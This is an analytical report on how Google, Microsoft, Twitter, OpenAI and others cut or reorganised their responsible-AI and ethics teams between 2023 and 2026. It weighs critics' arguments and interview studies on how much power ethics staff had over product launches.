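Google said in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) that it conducted these reviews for all generative AI projects and had carried out more than 500 that year, over twice as many as in 2022. The employees' description of narrower coverage may have been accurate in April and out of date by December. In one example from the update, Google weighed the danger of deepfakes against the benefit of realistic AI images of people to small businesses and creators, and decided to offer the technology with testing and filters. As with Microsoft's review totals, there is no figure for how many products the reviews stopped or delayed.

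### The break-up of Gennai's team

In January 2024 Gennai left her role, and Google split up the Responsible Innovation team, which then had about 30 people. About 90% of them moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, and 10% stayed, according to BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. That would have left around three people in a team responsible for all of Google's core services. Sara Tangdall, the team's lead specialist on the AI Principles, also left that month for a job at Salesforce.

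No layoffs were reported. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesman, said the change would strengthen and expand responsible-AI work by bringing it into an established trust and safety programme. BTW Media's Chinese edition reported that Gabriel would not say how Google would handle the team's reviews from then on. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* described employees as doubtful that the company could keep its promises on responsible AI.

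There was a practical case for the change. About 30 people had handled more than 500 reviews in a year, and Google was putting AI into more and more products. The company had already described plans in its 2023 update to fold AI reviews into its general risk-management system. Trust and safety also had experience with how people use products after release. But its abuse specialists usually focus on how a bad actor might misuse a chatbot, while the Bard reviewers had also worried about ordinary users who believe its answers or grow attached to it.

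Google moved Croak's side of the work in April 2024. Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible-AI teams in Google's research division would join Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety, where Google was spending more on testing. Pichai also said that Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features, a change that could address the patchwork of voluntary reviews.

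By February 2026 the work had two visible leaders, the heads of trust and safety at Google and of responsibility at DeepMind, who both signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). In the report itself, Google (2026) said that experts reviewed its AI launches to confirm that they met "rigorous responsibility standards".

### From DeepMind to global affairs

In August 2026 Google decided to move the DeepMind part again. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who had seen the internal email, reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would move to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy (summarised in Drecksler, 2026, *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team ...*). The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies how chatbots affect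 their users psychologically, one of the subjects that had worried Gennai's team before Bard.

Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and less able to see what the developers of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that employees also feared missing risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

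Google said that combining its safety and responsibility teams would give them more influence over models and products. Helen King, who leads the team, assured staff that its work would not change. It would keep its headcount, its access to DeepMind and its computing resources, and Google would continue to support publication of its research, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

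This explanation fits poorly with the one Pichai gave in 2024, when Google wanted responsibility staff near the people who built the models. Two years later it was separating them from the laboratory and promising that they would keep the same access. Google may keep that promise, but access that depends on an assurance from management is easier to lose than access that comes from sharing a laboratory.

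The complaint about independence is less straightforward. A team inside DeepMind answers to the people whose models it tests, so moving it out could free it from their deadlines. But global affairs represents Google to governments, and its leaders have reasons to dislike a finding that a new model is dangerous. Google had already tried keeping reviewers in that division, which included Gennai's team. Walker, the division's president, told the review council in 2022 that releasing AI was the company's priority.

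Earlier in August, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and Dean had left Google. Fortune (2026) reported that employees in London wondered whether Google was shifting power to its California headquarters. Moving the responsibility team out of the laboratory would be consistent with such a shift, but Google did not give that as a reason.

Google planned to complete the transfer in early September 2026. The press accounts date from the last days of August, and there is no public confirmation that the transfer happened on schedule.

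## Whether the cuts show that ethics staff lack power

Two of Google's reviewers advised against releasing Bard, and Google released it anyway. Critics of the 2023 cuts thought ethics staff across the industry were in much the same position. They argued that if a company can remove its ethics staff when they slow a launch, those staff only ever had the authority to advise.

The argument that the cuts show ethics staff lack power assumes that companies removed them because they slowed launches, which is hard to establish. It also treats job security and authority as the same thing. A company can close almost any department, including one whose approval it requires before a release, and a reviewer who loses her job next year may still be able to stop a product today. The assumed motive also fits poorly with the conclusion, because if ethics staff could only advise, a company in a hurry could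 have ignored them and had little need to remove them.

But a company might want to get rid of an ethics team even if the team has no veto. Platformer pointed out that ethics teams spell out risks that could cause a company legal trouble if they surfaced in a lawsuit. The teams' questions also take up engineers' time.

### What the critics argued

Timnit Gebru, the former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, made the harshest criticism in a Washington Post article that Prasashan reposted, calling companies' internal ethics work "window dressing" that they quickly drop when it becomes inconvenient or they need to save money. On this view, a cut made for either reason shows that the company never valued the work. Twitter's cropping audit is a counterexample, since it led the company to change a widely used product. Gebru could fairly reply that the audit needed executives' personal backing,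 and that under a new owner Twitter dismissed all but one of the team's 18 members.

Meredith Whittaker told Bloomberg, in the article reprinted by Insurance Journal, that ethics will not work unless it can "take precedence over profit and growth". Whittaker is a former Google manager who became president of the Signal Foundation, which supports private messaging. Her condition is very demanding, since hardly any department in a listed company outranks profit, and a company could fail to meet it without laying anyone off. Still, companies accept some limits that they will not waive to meet a launch date. Google kept its 100% requirement for child safety even as Jen Gennai suggested a lower score for fairness. Companies may be able to meet Whittaker's condition for particular harms, if not for ethics as a whole.

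Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team, thought companies saw AI ethics as "a cost center, not a revenue center". That would explain the cuts even if the companies were not hostile to the work. She expected the short-term saving to cost companies more in the long run. Of the critics, she came closest to the companies' own defence, because she also saw possible benefits in bringing ethics work closer to product development, if companies such as Microsoft and Meta were serious about it.

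Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, had worked on ethics and policy at DeepMind. In the Financial Times article reprinted by Creatori di Futuro, he objected to companies giving responsible AI a lower priority "for competition or for a push to market". This implies that the work once had some standing, whereas Gebru's criticism implies that it had very little. Google's earlier decision to hold back its Meena chatbot as too risky supports Strait, although it does not show that ethics staff made that decision.

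Josh Simons, a former AI ethics researcher at Facebook, deplored the cuts, calling responsible-AI teams "among the only internal bastions" that make engineers think about the people their systems affect. Without them, he said, algorithms were at the mercy of advertising. He also said that "engineers should not be deciding how society is shaped", which appears to contradict his defence of the teams. The Financial Times placed this remark after a passage about a team that Instagram set up in 2020, following the police murder of George Floyd. The team wanted to adjust the site's algorithms to boost discussions of race and highlight marginalised people's profiles.

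Both of Simons's views can be right. A company may need employees who notice harms, while decisions about what millions of people see should involve the public and regulators. If so, giving ethics staff a veto would solve only part of the problem, because unelected employees would still be making those decisions.

### Three explanations for the cuts

The critics' inference works best if companies were removing an obstacle to release. Fortune (2023) thought it was easy to see Microsoft's decision this way, as "the removal of bothersome friction". But the companies might simply have been saving money, or moving the work into product teams as some of them said. Each explanation leads to different expectations:

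| Explanation | Transfers | Replacements | Right to block a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cost-cutting | Few, because the aim is to save salaries | None while money is short | Unchanged on paper, with fewer people to use it |
| Moving the work into product teams | Most specialists move with the work | Product teams have named people with time for it | Passes to embedded staff or stays with a central office |
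| Removing an obstacle | Possible, but into jobs with less say over launches | None with the same independence | Withdrawn, narrowed or ignored |

The number of people dismissed does not settle whether ethics staff lack power, because the field is so small that one dismissal can matter. Microsoft closed its whole Ethics and Society team, but said that fewer than 10 people lost their jobs, which is under 0.1% of its 10,000 layoffs. A former employee of the social media company Snap told the Washington Post that its layoffs in summer 2022 included one of its only full-time specialists in machine-learning fairness, and that this derailed a new working group on the subject. Snap said it had no dedicated AI ethics team but continued to invest in safe and responsible products.

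Twitter dismissed about half its staff but 17 of the 18 people on its ethics team, so the team was probably not cut at random. But the disparity does not prove that Elon Musk saw the team as an obstacle, because an owner looking for savings would also start with people who bring in no revenue.

Transfers are ambiguous too, because a company might spread ethics specialists among product groups either to bring them closer to its engineers or to stop them acting together. The events at Microsoft offer some support for each explanation. Microsoft transferred most of the team in October 2022, John Montgomery told them that pressure for speed was the reason, and the last members lost their jobs in a mass layoff. Former members also told Platformer that leaders had lost interest in long-term thinking as they tried to ship AI faster than their rivals. But Microsoft later added full-time responsible-AI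 staff elsewhere, which is consistent with moving the work.

The idea that companies moved ethics work to other teams doesn't fit Twitch well. Twitch reportedly made all its AI teams accountable for bias, but a former member of its ethics team told the Washington Post that the company had also reassigned people who handled these issues alongside other duties to different topics. Cost-cutting seems the most likely explanation. The year before the cuts, the ethics team's principal product manager told streamers at the company's conference that Twitch was "committed to being a leader" in fair recommendations.

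The best evidence would be whether these teams could block a launch before the cuts and whether anyone could do so afterwards. There is no public evidence that any of the closed teams had that right. Employees said Microsoft launched Bing Image Creator without the two main protections that Ethics and Society proposed, which suggests that the team could not block a launch. The clearest example of reviewers failing to stop a launch is Bard, and Google had not laid off those reviewers. The layoffs are therefore weaker evidence than the Bard review that ethics staff lacked authority, though they are better evidence that ethics jobs were insecure.

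### What ethics workers told researchers

Two interview studies from the period describe how much influence ethics staff had day to day. Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews for the first, published in June 2023. Four of the interviews were with people in machine learning who did not focus on ethics. The researchers had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. One of the researchers worked at Google.

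The ethics workers described most product teams as friendly, but problems arose near a launch. A former ethics worker at a large company said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Product teams often asked for ethical advice only after they had trained a model, when a serious change would mean a delay. People who consulted the ethics team while a product was still an idea had a much better experience.

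Performance targets caused another problem. One interviewee had interned at a company that made money by keeping users engaged. He had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw any that was strong enough. Reorganisations also gave him three bosses in three months and made it hard to find out what colleagues had already tried.

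Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible-AI team at their employer. Six replied, and only one had. The sample is tiny, but the result is a bad sign for teams whose influence depended on personal contacts. Even so, the researchers rejected the idea that the work was all for show. Ethics workers did get products changed by finding allies and presenting unfairness as a flaw in product quality. Their success depended heavily on who happened to be on the product team.

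Ahlawat and colleagues conducted the 26 interviews for *Minimum Viable Ethics* at eight companies between February and July 2023, while the cuts were still going on. Several interviewees had already lost their jobs or lost them after the interview. One said that a team's work could disappear "overnight".

Some companies had made ethics reviews part of their normal release process, alongside checks for privacy and security. These reviews were often optional at first, and ethics staff had to chase product teams to take part. Once executives made them compulsory, product teams had to document a product's risks, and reviewers could ask for essential changes before release. Ahlawat and colleagues found that such a process strengthened ethics staff in negotiations, although product teams still made the final decision.

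This bargaining power did not amount to a veto, but it could change a product. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined release procedures joined a major project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." In another case, an ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive requests and answers in a generative AI product. The product team kept the feature because it thought customers would want it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

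Lawyers had the power that ethics staff lacked. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, that would override any amount of disagreement among executives. Ethics staff therefore tried to present their concerns as legal risks, but teams that relied on this argument had less time for harms that no law covered. One product manager saw "virtually no way" to make a product fairer if the change would seriously hurt its results and there was no legal risk in the near future.

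Many of the interviewees, however, saw their job as giving product teams good information about trade-offs, and did not think they should make the final decision. Critics tend to overlook that an ethics worker can want more influence without wanting the right to stop a launch.

### What changed after 2023

These interviews are now more than three years old. A more recent overview, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026), covers 161 studies of people working in the industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies, or about three quarters, mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners complained of too little time, money and staff, and of resistance from leaders when their work would delay a launch.

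The figure counts studies that mention the problem, so it does not mean that three quarters of companies have it. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. But many different research groups have reported the complaint over six years, so it is hard to attribute it to bitterness among people who lost their jobs in 2023.

The review also found progress. Before 2023, this work often depended on individual enthusiasts. More recent studies describe dedicated engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts, and established procedures for testing fairness. At some companies, documenting how a model performs now counts towards employees' performance targets. Practitioners still report far fewer staff for responsible AI than for building models, and some describe their jobs as insecure. Hiring more people to raise concerns also does not necessarily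 give them more power, because the company can continue to overrule them.

Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research. This is some reason for caution about the finding that companies have become more professional, although that finding also rests on studies by many outside researchers. It is no obvious reason to doubt the finding about low priority, which is unflattering to their employer's industry.

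A bigger limitation is that most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, such as predictive systems. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI, and they call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The review therefore has the least evidence about the products that Microsoft and Google were rushing to release in 2023.

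### Does moving the work into product teams help?

Companies that move ethics work into product teams rely on those teams' managers to make room for it. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, studied how such managers deal with generative AI. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in several countries who worked in product management, about half of whom described themselves as product managers. Google funded the research.

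The ethics workers in the earlier studies thought product managers had the power to decide, but the managers thought the important ethical decisions happened above them. They saw their own role as upholding standards that senior leaders had set. At larger companies, some assumed that a specialist team had already dealt with the risks, which is dangerous if the company has just closed that team. One said he was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

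One manager explained that promotions depended on shipping products, so stopping a release could hurt a colleague's career. In the survey, 37% mentioned a lack of incentives, and 77% said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" meant was a challenge for them or their team.

About 80% of respondents had taken at least one step to use AI responsibly. The most common was protecting private data, at 47%. Only 25% had audited a generative AI tool, and 14% had tested one by trying to make it fail. Individuals can take the simpler steps on their own, but audits and these tests usually need money, training and other people's time. Respondents who reported committed leaders had roughly two to four times the odds of taking each step, after the researchers adjusted for company size and industry. This is only a correlation based on self-reported answers, but it fits what the managers said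 in interviews.

The study supports Chowdhury's qualified view of moving the work into product teams. The move can work if leaders set clear duties and reward people for carrying them out. If leaders make everyone responsible without doing this, each person may assume that someone else is dealing with the problem. The study did not test what happens when ethics specialists join product teams, as Meta said its own did. Those specialists would know what to look for, but their managers would still have to ship a product.

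### A later case at OpenAI

In March 2023, while larger companies were cutting their responsible-AI teams, OpenAI told the Washington Post that it was expanding its teams for policy research, trust and safety, and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend). A departure in 2026 raised the question of how much room OpenAI gave to ethics specialists.

Chloé Bakalar, reportedly OpenAI's only full-time ethicist, left at the end of July 2026 after about a year. The Financial Times broke the news, according to the Tencent Research Institute commentary *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* ("Silicon Valley's giants no longer need ethicists, again") (波波夫, 2026). Bakalar had studied ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness. OpenAI praised her work and said it would no longer have a single chief ethics officer.

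The commentary attributes Bakalar's departure to commercial pressure, but quotes neither her nor anyone else who would know. Her career shows how often companies reorganize this work. She joined Facebook in 2019 on condition that she could work directly with engineers, and became an embedded ethicist in the Responsible AI team that Meta later broke up. OpenAI's decision not to put one person in charge of ethics resembles Microsoft's argument in 2023 that no single team could be responsible for it. Whether it is a good decision depends on who has taken over her work and how much time they have for it.
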